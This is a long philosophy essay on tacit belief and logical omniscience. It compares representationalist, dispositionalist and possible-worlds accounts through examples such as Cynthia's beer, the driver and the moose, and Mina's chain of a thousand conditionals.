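In *Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs* (1992), Mark Crimmins proposed that, roughly, someone tacitly believes p if her dispositions to think and reason are as they would be if she explicitly believed p. This test does not mention derivation. Cynthia plans, answers questions and reacts much as she would if she had a separate record of "fewer than 100 bottles", so she tacitly believes it.

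Other representationalists avoid the problem of number by comparing the mind to a map. A single map of a kitchen shows that the fridge is left of the sink, that the sink is right of the fridge, and that the fridge is nearer to the door than the oven is, without a separate inscription for each. If you move the fridge on the map, all of these change together. But the comparison makes it harder to explain how people hold inconsistent beliefs, or beliefs that leave details open, such as that there are some lakes east of the mountain, because a map has to put the lakes in particular places. Maps also seem to contain too much. If three towns on someone's map form a triangle, its angles add up to 180 degrees, but a person who has never studied geometry does not believe that they do.

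### Too many tacit beliefs

Being able to derive something quickly may not be enough for believing it. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who remembers the rule can work this out in about a second, but Schwitzgebel thinks most people do not believe it until they have done so. Requiring a faster derivation would not help much, since it may well take longer to read "16,423,300.6" and see that it is more than four, which people plausibly believe already, than to add 1, 1 and 2.

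Schwitzgebel takes the example to support Robert Audi's 1994 distinction between having a belief and being disposed to form one. The distinction also applies to Joe and his 156 eggs. Someone who could derive the answer quickly would soon have the belief if the question came up, but she may not have it already. So representationalists need more than the distinction between core and tacit beliefs. Among the propositions a person has not stored, they also need to distinguish those she believes from those she would only come to believe.

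Crimmins's test handles the example better. Suppose a teacher who knows the rule has 112 stickers to share equally among three pupils. If she had a record that 112 is not divisible by 3, she would expect some to be left over. If she instead deals out all the stickers before noticing that there is one too many, she is not acting as if she had the record, so she does not tacitly believe that 112 is not divisible by 3. But the test makes tacit belief depend on a person's dispositions, whatever she has stored. If nearly all of Cynthia's beliefs about her beer are tacit, a representationalist who accepts the test has to explain nearly all of them as opponents of representationalism would.

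Schwitzgebel also argues that if a person has any conflicting representations, she may turn out to believe everything tacitly, since everything follows from a contradiction. For example, suppose Cynthia has stored both that there is beer in the fridge and, after a text from her roommate, that there is none. She could reason like this:

1. There is beer in the fridge.
2. So either there is beer in the fridge or Cynthia is the Pope.
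3. There is no beer in the fridge.
4. So Cynthia is the Pope.

Each step is valid and the argument is short. But this objection seems weaker than the one about 112. People who notice that they have contradicted themselves usually drop one of the two claims, and hardly anyone would go on to step 2. A representationalist can say that a proposition is swiftly derivable only if the person's habits of reasoning would lead her to it. But the representationalist would still have to say which habits count, and many people have the habit of adding up digits.

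### Which belief does Cynthia store?

If there is a real difference between core and tacit beliefs, there should be a fact about which of Cynthia's beliefs are core. She may store the belief that there is beer in the fridge and derive the belief that there is Lucky Lager, or the reverse. She may also store both, or derive both from something else. In ordinary life, nobody cares which is true. According to Schwitzgebel, nothing in cognitive science supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for one.

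Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, had already suggested a test in reply to a similar argument about the number of planets. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it. So someone who has stored that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, should judge the first to be true more quickly than the second. They think questions about which beliefs people have stored are empirical and have definite answers.

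Schwitzgebel doubts that response times can settle the matter, because they also depend on how long it takes to process the words and on other sources of difficulty. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum partly agree. They note that it may take longer to remember the password for a website you rarely visit than to judge that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, although you have stored the password and have probably never considered the comparison. They therefore make only relative predictions, for example that people will retrieve a representation more easily if they have retrieved it before. This is probably true, but it would not tell us much about Cynthia, because practice makes people faster at most things, whether they retrieve the answer or work it out. Asking her about Lucky Lager several times might also cause her to store an answer she had previously derived.

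The same difficulty comes up when representationalists explain what Cynthia does. Schwitzgebel calls it the Problem of Causal Specification in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), the chapter from which the 2025 excerpt comes. When Cynthia gets up from the sofa to fetch a beer, a representationalist has to say that some particular representations caused her to. Candidates include "there's beer in the fridge", "there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the door" and "there's beer in the usual place". Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd to tell someone who gave the first explanation that he was wrong because a brain scan had shown that the second representation was the real cause.

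If the scan showed that Cynthia had retrieved a record about Lucky Lager, it would be absurd to deny that she got up because she believed there was beer, but I do not think a representationalist has to deny it. Her belief that there was beer would still explain why she got up, just as a bull may charge because a cape is moving even if it saw the cape moving to the left. Schwitzgebel's objection works better against the claim that there must be exactly one right list of the representations involved. Neither ordinary explanations nor current experiments give us much reason to accept that claim.

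### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's verdict on Juliet, the professor whose conduct conflicts with her egalitarian arguments, rests on dispositionalism, which identifies a belief with a cluster of dispositions to act, think and perhaps feel. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he calls the cluster that we are apt to associate with a belief its "dispositional stereotype". Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge will typically:

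- say so if asked, look in the fridge when she wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest
- say to herself that there is beer in the fridge, and feel surprised if she opens the door and finds none
- conclude that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house.

The first group consists of behavioural dispositions, the second mostly of dispositions to have conscious experiences, and the third of dispositions to draw conclusions. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and some are more central to the stereotype than others, so there can be in-between cases such as Juliet's.

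On this view the problem of number goes away, because a dispositionalist does not need to count beliefs. Cynthia has one complicated set of dispositions, which matches the stereotypes for both "there is beer in the fridge" and "there are fewer than 101 bottles in the fridge". One thing can fit countless descriptions. A coastline, for example, can be jagged, mostly west-facing and less than 101 miles long without storing any of these facts.

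Dispositionalism also explains why the case of 112 is different. Cynthia would laugh if you told her there were a million bottles in her fridge, but someone who had not done the sum might well believe you if you told her that 112 is divisible by 3. She would correct herself on reflection, but she lacks most of the dispositions that go with already having an opinion.

The view allows only a limited form of closure. Since drawing conclusions is part of the stereotype, someone who never drew any conclusion from p would be a poor example of a believer in p. But a believer can miss a particular conclusion and still believe p, because no single disposition is necessary. A belief tends to share most of its dispositions with its obvious consequences and few with its remote ones. This fits the examples so far, but it doesn't give a rule for which consequences someone believes.

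Dispositionalists think a believer's internal workings do not matter, provided they support the right dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It is natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even though we have no idea what is in his head. A representationalist who learnt that he had no stored representations would have to say that he had no beliefs about football, even though he behaved like a fan.

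### The program that brings its queen out early

The chess program in Dennett's *A Cure for the Common Code* (1978) is a harder case for representationalists than Cynthia's fridge. The designer of a rival program says that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The program's many specific strategies together make it nearly always try to move its queen early. But its code doesn't contain the instruction "get the queen out early", or anything from which that instruction is swiftly derivable. So if the program had this belief, it would be neither explicit nor tacit.

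Most philosophers deny that a program like this literally has beliefs, but people could have similar habits. A club player who has never formed a policy about queens might always bring hers out early because she likes open positions, gets bored with pawns and once won a prize with a queen sacrifice. If a representationalist says that she believes in getting the queen out early because that is how she plays, it is unclear why he thinks other beliefs require representations.

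In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor responded by limiting what representationalism claims. He required an explicit representation only where a belief or other attitude occurs as an episode in someone's thinking. A chess player who thinks "queen out early, so I'll move this pawn first" must explicitly represent that her queen should come out early, but she need not if her habit of bringing it out early just results from her other preferences.

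This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, and a dispositionalist could draw it in nearly the same place. The program's habit affects only its own moves, and does not lead it to expect early queen moves from opponents or recommend them to anyone. The program therefore lacks most of the dispositions we would expect in someone who believed that queens should come out early. The club player is a better candidate for having that belief if she also criticises other people for not bringing their queens out early.

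### Evidence for stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists can describe what believers do but cannot explain it. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and its structure explains why it then breaks. Similarly, they think Cynthia's disposition to go to the fridge is not enough to get her off the sofa. Something also has to happen in her mind, and the best candidate is that she activates a representation.

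Their clearest example is a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. The researchers asked some people to make a pile of spades and clubs, and others to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. In an ordinary pack these are the same cards, but the second group was much slower and made more mistakes. A representationalist can explain this by how the two groups represented the task. Someone who represents it with negations has to recognise a spade as a spade and then work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but that restates the result without explaining it.

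The experiment also bears on closure under equivalence. "This is a spade or a club" and "this is neither a diamond nor a heart" are equivalent for anyone sorting a normal pack, but people use them differently. We should expect this if reasoning depends on how a person represents a fact as well as on which fact it is. The same idea could explain how Chip can believe that his security code is 107 without believing that it is the 28th prime number.

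Carlo Reverberi and colleagues found evidence in 2012 that people make some simple inferences unconsciously. They showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3, as it would have if they had merely associated the two numbers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies rules of inference automatically to representations of the right form. If so, people may draw some consequences of their beliefs without ever considering them. But the experiment tested only one step from a sentence that the participants had just read, so it does not show that people draw every consequence of the beliefs they have built up over a lifetime.

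Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a dull job turning knobs, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Afterwards, those paid $1 said they liked the job more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie. Those paid $1 thought they had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the job had been fun and that they had not really lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this shows that beliefs are inner states with their own causes and effects, which ordinary people would not have predicted.

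Many people believe "I am a good person" and hardly any of them say so, so this is at least an example of an unstated belief that helps to explain what people do. The experiment less clearly supports the claim that such beliefs are stored. A dispositionalist can accept that people who think well of themselves tend to revise their other opinions to protect that view, and can add this tendency to the belief's dispositional stereotype. That doesn't explain where the tendency comes from, but neither does calling the belief a stored representation, unless we can also say why representations of that kind cause discomfort when they conflict.

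Schwitzgebel replies to the charge of being unscientific in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He doesn't object to research on the mind's underlying workings, but he thinks it will tell us about the minds of humans or mammals, whereas an account of belief should also cover possible aliens. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert is just being disposed to act and feel as extraverts do. Discovering what produces these dispositions in the human brain would be interesting, but someone with the same dispositions and a different brain would be just as extraverted.

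Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject the suggestion that the two sides are answering different questions, one about what belief is and the other about how humans manage to have beliefs. They hold that if representations explain why beliefs behave as they do, then beliefs are relations to representations. They admit that their view "makes a hash" of our intuitions about who believes what, but they would rather give up the intuitions than the view.

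I think their experiments give good evidence that people reason with structured representations, but fairly weak evidence that unstated beliefs are stored. The card sorters had just been told what to do, and the participants in the 2012 study had just read the sentence about the numbers. A dispositionalist can accept that both groups used representations and still deny that Cynthia has a separate representation for each of her beliefs.

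*Lack of Attitude* (2026), a chapter in *The Nature of Belief*, the Oxford collection that includes Schwitzgebel's chapter, rejects both views. It argues that when we attribute beliefs to people, we use idealised models of their unconscious dispositions, and that no robust, lasting state has to correspond to each attribution. An economist may use a demand curve to predict what shoppers will buy, although no shopper has a demand curve in her head. If attributing beliefs is like this, whether Cynthia stores the belief about beer or the one about Lucky Lager may be a bad question, even if both attributions are useful. But without some way to tell good models from bad ones, the approach cannot explain why we should credit her with a belief about Lucky Lager but not with one about 112.

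### What to say about the driver

A representationalist who accepts tacit beliefs would say that the driver has just formed an explicit belief that there is a moose ahead, and that she probably stored long ago the belief that moose are huge. Her belief that a moose is larger than a golf ball would be tacit, because it follows easily from what she already believes about the sizes of moose and golf balls.

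Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count only stored representations as literally believed. On their view, the driver probably does not believe that the moose is larger than a golf ball, although she could infer it at once. This sounds odd, but they can still explain the swerve by her stored belief that moose are huge. They have more difficulty with some of the other beliefs an interpreter would attribute to her, such as that the moose is not about to explode and that the road in the left lane will hold the car. She is unlikely to have stored all of these, and she had only half a second to infer them. They could reply that she did not need these beliefs to swerve, as long as she did not believe the opposite, but then some of the beliefs that interpreters attribute to her are only an absence of doubt.

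A dispositionalist can say that she believes all of it, including the part about the golf ball, because she would be astonished to meet a moose that fitted in her pocket and would think that anyone who expected one was joking. This view fits better with how people ordinarily talk about belief. But when a dispositionalist says that she swerved because she believed the moose was large, he is saying only that someone with her dispositions could be expected to swerve. He leaves it to psychologists to find out what made her turn the wheel at that moment.

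## Why do possible-worlds theories make belief closed under every entailment?

Dispositionalists can credit the driver with any number of beliefs, but they have no rule for which consequences of her beliefs she also believes. The logician and philosopher Jaakko Hintikka supplied one in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In his model, an agent's belief state is the set of possible worlds that she has not ruled out. She believes whatever is true in all of them, which includes everything her beliefs entail.

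Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, explains the idea with rain. Someone who does not know whether it is raining has to allow for worlds where it is and worlds where it is not. When she sees rain outside, she stops allowing for the dry ones, so learning something means ruling out worlds. Hintikka called these worlds "model sets" and later "scenarios", and he complained that philosophers who called them worlds were showing "intellectual megalomania". For most purposes, a scenario need only settle a few questions.

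### The driver's two worlds

Suppose that only three propositions matter to the driver:

- M: a moose is ahead.
- L: a large object is ahead.
- W: the road is wet.

Each is true or false, which gives eight combinations. As with the golf ball, M does not strictly entail L, but we pretend that it does for simplicity. (If we didn't, the driver's belief that moose are large would still rule out miniature moose, and the result would be the same.) This excludes the two combinations with a moose and no large object, which leaves six possible worlds.

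| World | M | L | W | Has the driver ruled it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | no |
| 2 | true | true | false | no |
| 3 | false | true | true | yes |
| 4 | false | true | false | yes |
| 5 | false | false | true | yes |
| 6 | false | false | false | yes |

She has seen the moose but has not noticed the state of the road, so her belief state consists of worlds 1 and 2. L is true in both, so she believes that a large object is ahead. "L or W" is also true in both, so she believes that too. W is true in world 1 and false in world 2, so she has no view about whether the road is wet. If she then hears water under her tyres, she rules out world 2 and comes to believe W.

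To prove closure in general, let S be the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out, P the set of worlds where p is true, and Q the set of worlds where q is true. S ⊆ P means that every world in S is also in P.

1. The agent believes p, so S ⊆ P, and p entails q, so P ⊆ Q.
2. Therefore S ⊆ Q, which means that the agent believes q.

The proof holds however hard it is to see that p entails q. The other closure principles follow as easily. If p and q are equivalent, P and Q are the same set, so S lies inside both or neither. If S lies inside P and inside Q, it lies inside their overlap, where p and q are both true, so an agent who believes p and believes q also believes their conjunction. An agent can recognise only entailments that hold, so closure under recognised entailment is a special case of closure under entailment.

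### What the theory explains and what it gets wrong

This explains people's unstated beliefs very simply. Cynthia has ruled out every world where her fridge contains more than a few bottles, so she gets her endless beliefs about the number of bottles all at once, and nobody needs to decide which of them she stores. Every world compatible with what the driver believes contains a full-sized moose and ordinary golf balls, so she believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, even though she has never compared them.

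But the theory also implies that Emma believes the keys are not in the second drawer, and that Joe already believes there are 156 eggs in the box. The problem is worse in mathematics. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, point out that first-year students can believe the basic axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In Hintikka's model the students do believe the theorem, and so do toddlers who have never heard of the axioms, because it is true in every possible world and therefore in all the worlds that anyone has left open.

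Possible-worlds theories also have trouble with mathematical mistakes. *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks 2007) argues that, on such a theory, nobody could believe anything impossible. Suppose someone thinks that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. There is no world where 91 is prime, so the set of worlds compatible with her beliefs would have to be empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so she would believe everything, including that she is a moose. Since nobody believes everything, the theory implies that nobody has ever had a false mathematical belief.

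Equivalent propositions also cause problems outside mathematics. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, and many philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, hold that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence means. If so, "Hesperus appears in the morning sky" and "Phosphorus appears in the morning sky" are true in exactly the same worlds, and possible-worlds theories treat them as the same proposition. An astronomer who accepted only the second sentence would then both believe and not believe that proposition.

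### Stalnaker's argument from action

Stalnaker knew about these problems and still defended the theory, because he thought it followed from what beliefs do. In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker (1984) contrasts a "linguistic" picture of the mind, which models thoughts on sentences, with a "pragmatic" one, which starts from action. In the pragmatic picture, to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if p and your other beliefs were true. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, sets out how Stalnaker gets from here to possible worlds. The argument is roughly this:

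1. Beliefs and desires are states that guide action and explain it.
2. To do this, they have to distinguish between ways the world might be, because an action that would satisfy the agent's desires in some worlds would fail in others.
3. How the agent represents these possibilities is not essential to guiding or explaining action.
4. So if two beliefs distinguish the same possibilities, they have the same content.

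For example, swerving protects the driver in worlds where a large animal, such as a moose, is in her lane, and is pointless in worlds where the lane is empty. She may think of the moose as larger than a golf ball or of the golf ball as smaller than the moose, but swerving works in the same worlds either way. An alien who represented the road quite differently could have the same belief.

The pragmatic condition alone would not connect the driver's beliefs to moose, so Stalnaker adds a causal one. A tree's rings indicate its age because, in normal conditions, it has a hundred rings only if it is a hundred years old. Similarly, the driver believes that there is a moose ahead partly because, in good conditions, she would be in her present state only if there were one. But rings that indicate that a tree is a hundred years old also indicate everything this entails, such as that the tree is more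 than fifty.

Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, shows that the two conditions together lead to closure. If the driver would be in her state only if a moose were ahead, then she would be in it only if a large object were ahead. She is also disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if a large object were ahead and her other beliefs, including the one about the moose, were true. So she meets both conditions for believing that a large object is ahead, and the same reasoning applies to every other consequence of her beliefs.

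Stalnaker admits that if he had proposed the possible-worlds theory only to fit our intuitions about belief, the mathematical examples would refute it. But he thinks he also has an argument that the theory is right, so he looks for another explanation of the examples.

The third step seems the weakest. How an agent represents the world often affects which action she chooses, even though it doesn't affect whether that action succeeds. Bjerring and Tang cite an example from Hartry Field. Some people believe that they can divide a 60-degree angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, and others might believe that a particular map needs more than four colours to keep neighbouring regions distinct. Neither belief is true in any possible world, so the two are true in exactly the same worlds. But someone acting on the first would get out a compass, and someone acting on the second would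 get out coloured pencils. If beliefs are the states that guide action, these look like two different beliefs.

### Ignorance of what sentences say

Stalnaker replies that someone who seems ignorant of mathematics is really ignorant of which proposition a sentence expresses. In one example, Chip, whose security code is 107, uses a cash machine that offers a prize to customers whose code is the 28th prime number. He wants the prize but does not claim it. According to Stalnaker, Chip believes that his code is the 28th prime, because this is the same proposition as that his code is 107. He does not realise that the words on the screen express this proposition.

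The same applies to pure mathematics. In Soysal's example, Ola does not seem to know that 5,801 is prime. Stalnaker would describe this as not knowing that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses a necessary truth. That fact about the sentence is contingent, because English speakers could have used "prime" to mean "even". So Ola can leave open some worlds where the sentence expresses a truth and others where it doesn't. Likewise, a person who thinks that 91 is prime has a false belief about the sentence "91 is prime", which is possible because that sentence expresses a truth in some worlds.

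This works well in some cases. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines walking around in a T-shirt, sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The two temperatures are the same, so he is unsure what "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to, not how warm it is.

It works less well when the person understands all the words. Schwarz recently explained to his ten-year-old daughter why adding up a number's digits is a test for divisibility by 3. For a number with two digits, a and b, the explanation goes:

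10a + b = 9a + (a + b)

Since 9a is always divisible by 3, dividing the number by 3 leaves the same remainder as dividing a + b by 3. None of these steps would have been news to her, even if we treat each step as information about sentences. In Schwarz's other example, he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knows how every piece can move and where they all stand, but he does not work out in time what follows. He is thinking about a board, so it seems wrong to say that he failed to understand a sentence.

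Even where Stalnaker's reply is plausible, closure undermines it, as he himself pointed out. Suppose Ola has learnt a system of logic that consists of a few axioms and some rules for deriving further sentences from them. Let T be a theorem so hard to prove that she has no idea whether it is true. The problem is this:

1. Ola believes that each axiom sentence expresses a necessary truth.
2. She believes that any sentence derivable from such sentences by the rules also expresses a necessary truth.
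3. T is derivable from the axioms by the rules. This is a mathematical fact, so it holds in every possible world.
4. So in every world that Ola has not ruled out, T expresses a necessary truth.
5. So Ola believes that T expresses a necessary truth.

The conclusion is what Ola was supposed not to believe. Switching from beliefs about numbers to beliefs about sentences doesn't solve the problem, because beliefs about sentences have consequences too. Bjerring and Tang give a one-step example. An agent believes that the sentences "it rains" and "if it rains, then AC Milan's game will be cancelled" are true, and knows that *modus ponens* lets one derive the second half of the conditional from them. It follows that she believes the sentence "AC Milan's game will be cancelled" is true. Nobody would object to that, but the same reasoning applies to a proof with a thousand steps.

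Speaks gives a shorter version of the objection, which Soysal illustrates with the sentence "197 × 49 = 9,653". Anyone who understands this sentence presumably believes that it means that 197 × 49 = 9,653. Since the multiplication is correct in every world, this belief entails that the sentence is true, so by closure everyone who understands the sentence believes that it is true. Soysal thinks Stalnaker can resist this version by denying that understanding the sentence requires such a belief. Perhaps it only requires believing that the longer sentence "'197 × 49 = 9,653' means that 197 × 49 = 9,653" is true, whatever it means. The case of Ola is harder to resist, because logic students plainly do learn axioms and rules. Stalnaker answers that a person may have several separate belief states, each closed under entailment, and may fail to combine them.

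### Is closure a harmless idealisation?

Another defence is to admit that no human is logically omniscient but say that the theory describes an idealised agent. Idealising can mean leaving out a complication, as physicists do when they ignore friction. In *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, Yap defends the logic that grew out of Hintikka's work in this way, as a description that resembles the idealised models of science.

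Whether this idealisation is harmless depends on what we want to explain. We can ignore the limits of the driver's reasoning if we only want to know why she swerved, because the consequences that matter are obvious, but we can't ignore such limits if we want to know why someone bought a calculator. Stalnaker himself argued in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991) that a logically omniscient agent would have no use for deductive reasoning, so the idealisation distorts every situation in which someone reasons, deliberates or computes. A theory based on rational action ought to explain a range of activities, including these.

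Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects more bluntly. He is criticizing the view that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, which requires certainty about every logical truth, but his objection also applies to possible-worlds theories. He thinks ignoring the limits of human memory and speed only makes the theorist's work easier, and that is no reason to believe an absurd consequence of the resulting theory.

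"Ideal" can also mean perfectly rational, and Hintikka's 1962 defence of his model relied partly on this sense. Suppose a man says that he knows certain premises but does not know whether q, when q in fact follows from them. Hintikka called this position "indefensible" because he thought that if we showed the man that q follows, using an argument he would accept, it would be irrational of him to keep saying that he did not know.

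Jago argues that this defence is either wrong or empty. Some valid arguments are too long for anyone to read, and some people with unusual views about logic would reject others, so closure goes well beyond the arguments that a person would accept. Hintikka could drop the condition that the man would accept the argument, and say that his position is indefensible whenever a proof of q from the premises exists. But this only restates that q follows from what the man knows, and does not explain why he should know q.

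Smithies (2015) argues in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* that rationality requires logical omniscience. Smithies uses an example from David Christensen, which Dogramaci also discusses. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she does not conclude that she is in danger. This is clearly irrational. If it is irrational to miss a simple consequence of your beliefs, and every logical consequence can be reached by a series of simple steps, then it seems that a perfectly rational person would have to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs.

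Dogramaci replies that Kelly ought to draw the conclusion because she ought to care whether she is in danger, but she has no such reason to care about Fermat's Last Theorem. He follows Gilbert Harman in holding that people should avoid cluttering their minds with pointless consequences, such as that either birds fly or the moon is made of cheese. On this view, rationality requires you to believe a consequence only if you both are interested in it, or ought to be, and find it simple or recognise it. It does not require you to calculate as much as possible, just as nobody ought to count the jellybeans in every jar.

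A mathematician who badly wants to prove a conjecture is a harder case, since the proof may consist entirely of simple steps and she is interested in where it ends. But many other simple steps lead nowhere useful, and she cannot tell which ones to take an interest in until she has found the proof. It would be harsh to call her irrational for not having found it. Even if Smithies were right that she falls short of an ideal, this would only be a claim about what she ought to believe. To explain why she is still working on the proof, an interpreter needs to know that she does not yet believe the conjecture.

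A last defense of closure is that it holds for the information an agent has implicitly, whether or not she can use it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses Stalnaker's example of a simple machine in which one part detects whether a first number is odd or even and another part does the same for a second number. Together, the two parts have the information about whether the sum of the numbers is odd, but the machine cannot respond to it until someone adds a third part that combines their outputs. Like Stalnaker, the paper treats the third part as giving the machine access to information it already had.

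Information in this sense may well be closed under entailment, and Joe has the information that there are 156 eggs in his box. But if nothing Joe does can yet depend on that information, calling it a belief breaks the connection between belief and action that led Stalnaker to possible worlds.

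## Can belief be closed under the easy consequences only?

Joe has not worked out that his box holds 156 eggs, and first-year students have not worked out that the axioms of arithmetic imply Fermat's Last Theorem. But almost everyone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, also believes that the streets are wet. A natural intermediate principle would be that belief is closed under easy inferences but not under hard ones.

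Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, call an agent logically competent if she does not miss the trivial consequences of her beliefs, meaning that she can immediately answer "yes" when asked about one. They think we need this kind of competence to explain ordinary actions. Suppose a man in fragile health sees that it is snowing heavily and believes that if it is, he should wear a winter jacket. He puts the jacket on. If he had missed the conclusion that he should wear it, his two beliefs and his wish to stay well would not have led him to do so.

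What counts as trivial depends on the person, since a logician sees at a glance some consequences that a beginner has to work out. Bjerring and Skipper therefore measure difficulty in steps. Each step is one application of a simple rule of inference, such as *modus ponens*, which takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q".

### How easy steps add up

Suppose that belief is closed under single steps, so that an agent believes whatever she could infer from her beliefs in one step. Mina is reading a very long logic puzzle. It tells her that p0 is true, and it also contains a thousand conditionals in no particular order: "if p0 then p1", "if p1 then p2" and so on, up to "if p999 then p1000". She has read all of these clues and believes each one. Then:

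1. Mina believes p0 and "if p0 then p1", so she believes p1.
2. She believes p1 and "if p1 then p2", so she believes p2.
3. After 998 more steps of the same kind, she believes p1000.

But someone who has only just read the clues need not believe p1000. This is the collapse argument, and it applies well beyond puzzles. A long proof is a chain of short steps, and under closure the conclusion of each step can serve as a premise for the next. An agent whose beliefs are closed under easy steps therefore believes everything that anyone could prove from those beliefs. Choosing even easier rules does not help if long proofs can still be broken down into steps that use them.

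The argument shows that anyone who is not logically omniscient must sometimes believe the premises of an easy inference without believing its conclusion. It does not rely on possible worlds or any other theory of belief.

One way to accept this is to count steps only from what the agent has stored, as representationalists do when they say that tacit beliefs follow swiftly from explicit ones. If "swiftly" means within five steps and Mina has stored only the clues, she believes p5 but not p6, although p6 is one step from p5. This stops the chain, but it is hard to see why it should stop at p5.

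### Explicit and implicit belief

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished explicit from implicit belief. An agent explicitly believes what she actively holds true, and implicitly believes everything that follows from it. Only implicit belief is closed under entailment, so Mina implicitly believes p1000 but need not believe it explicitly.

Levesque's term "implicit" covers very different cases. In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson uses the word for mental states whose content a person cannot put into words even when prompted, and mentions closure as one reason for attributing such states. Mina may be unable to put her implicit belief in p1000 into words even when prompted, but the driver could say at once that a moose is larger than a golf ball.

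To model explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations. A situation can make a sentence true, false, neither or both, and an agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation compatible with her explicit beliefs. Suppose that in one situation compatible with Mina's explicit beliefs, p0 is both true and false, and p1 is not true. Levesque reads "if p0 then p1" as "not p0, or p1", which is true in this situation because p0 is false there. Mina can therefore explicitly believe p0 and "if p0 then p1" without explicitly believing p1.

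This stops the chain too early, since it also allows someone to believe the premises about the rain without believing that the streets are wet. It also gives the agent too many other beliefs. Sedlár and Vigiani note that Levesque's explicit belief is still closed under a weaker logic called first-degree entailment. In this logic, "p" entails "p or q" for any q, so the driver explicitly believes that there is a moose ahead or Lisbon is in Peru. She also believes every other consequence in this logic, however long its derivation. Bjerring and Skipper object that this makes her omniscient about a different logic. They add that a theorem-proving program may use only classical rules and still miss consequences because it runs out of time, so a weaker logic would misdescribe how it reasons.

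*Belief in Truthmaker Semantics* (Jago 2024) develops Stephen Yablo's idea that belief depends on subject matter as well as truth. You may believe that you locked the front door without believing that any future evidence to the contrary is misleading, because the second belief is partly about evidence and the first is only about the door. In the basic version of Jago's account, believing one thing guarantees believing another only if the second introduces no new subject matter. So believing "there is a moose ahead" does not guarantee believing "there is a moose ahead or Lisbon is in Peru". But if "if p then q" again means "not p, or q", the account does not guarantee that belief is closed under *modus ponens* either.

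### Awareness

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (preliminary version 1985, full version 1988), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept Levesque's distinction between implicit and explicit belief, and proposed that people need to be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. On their account, an agent explicitly believes p if she implicitly believes p and is aware of p. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, describes this combination as the standard way to model the distinction.

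The filter works well for King William, who believed that he could avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. It works less well for Mina. She explicitly believes "if p999 then p1000", so she is aware of that sentence and presumably of its parts, including p1000. Since she also implicitly believes p1000, she counts as explicitly believing it. In general, if being aware of a sentence means understanding it, people still count as explicitly believing difficult consequences of their beliefs, as long as they understand them.

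Fagin and Halpern also allowed other readings of awareness. For example, an agent might be "aware" only of sentences whose truth she can work out within a certain time. This would exclude p1000 if Mina has only a minute. But then the interpreter has to know in advance which sentences she can work out in a minute, and the logic doesn't specify them.

### Stored beliefs and incomplete rules

Kurt Konolige took a more mechanical approach in *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, a 1984 Stanford thesis that led to a book in 1986. In his model, an agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and she believes every sentence she can derive from the base with those rules. The rules can be incomplete, in which case she may not believe everything that follows from the base. If they are complete, she believes the same things as in a possible-worlds model.

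What Mina believes then depends on her rules. If she has no rule equivalent to *modus ponens*, she does not believe even p1, unless it is in the base. If she has *modus ponens*, she believes p1000, because the model puts no limit on how often she uses a rule. We could get a result in between by changing the rule. For example, we could label each belief with the number of steps it took to derive and stop *modus ponens* from applying after ten steps. Mina would then believe p10 but not p11.

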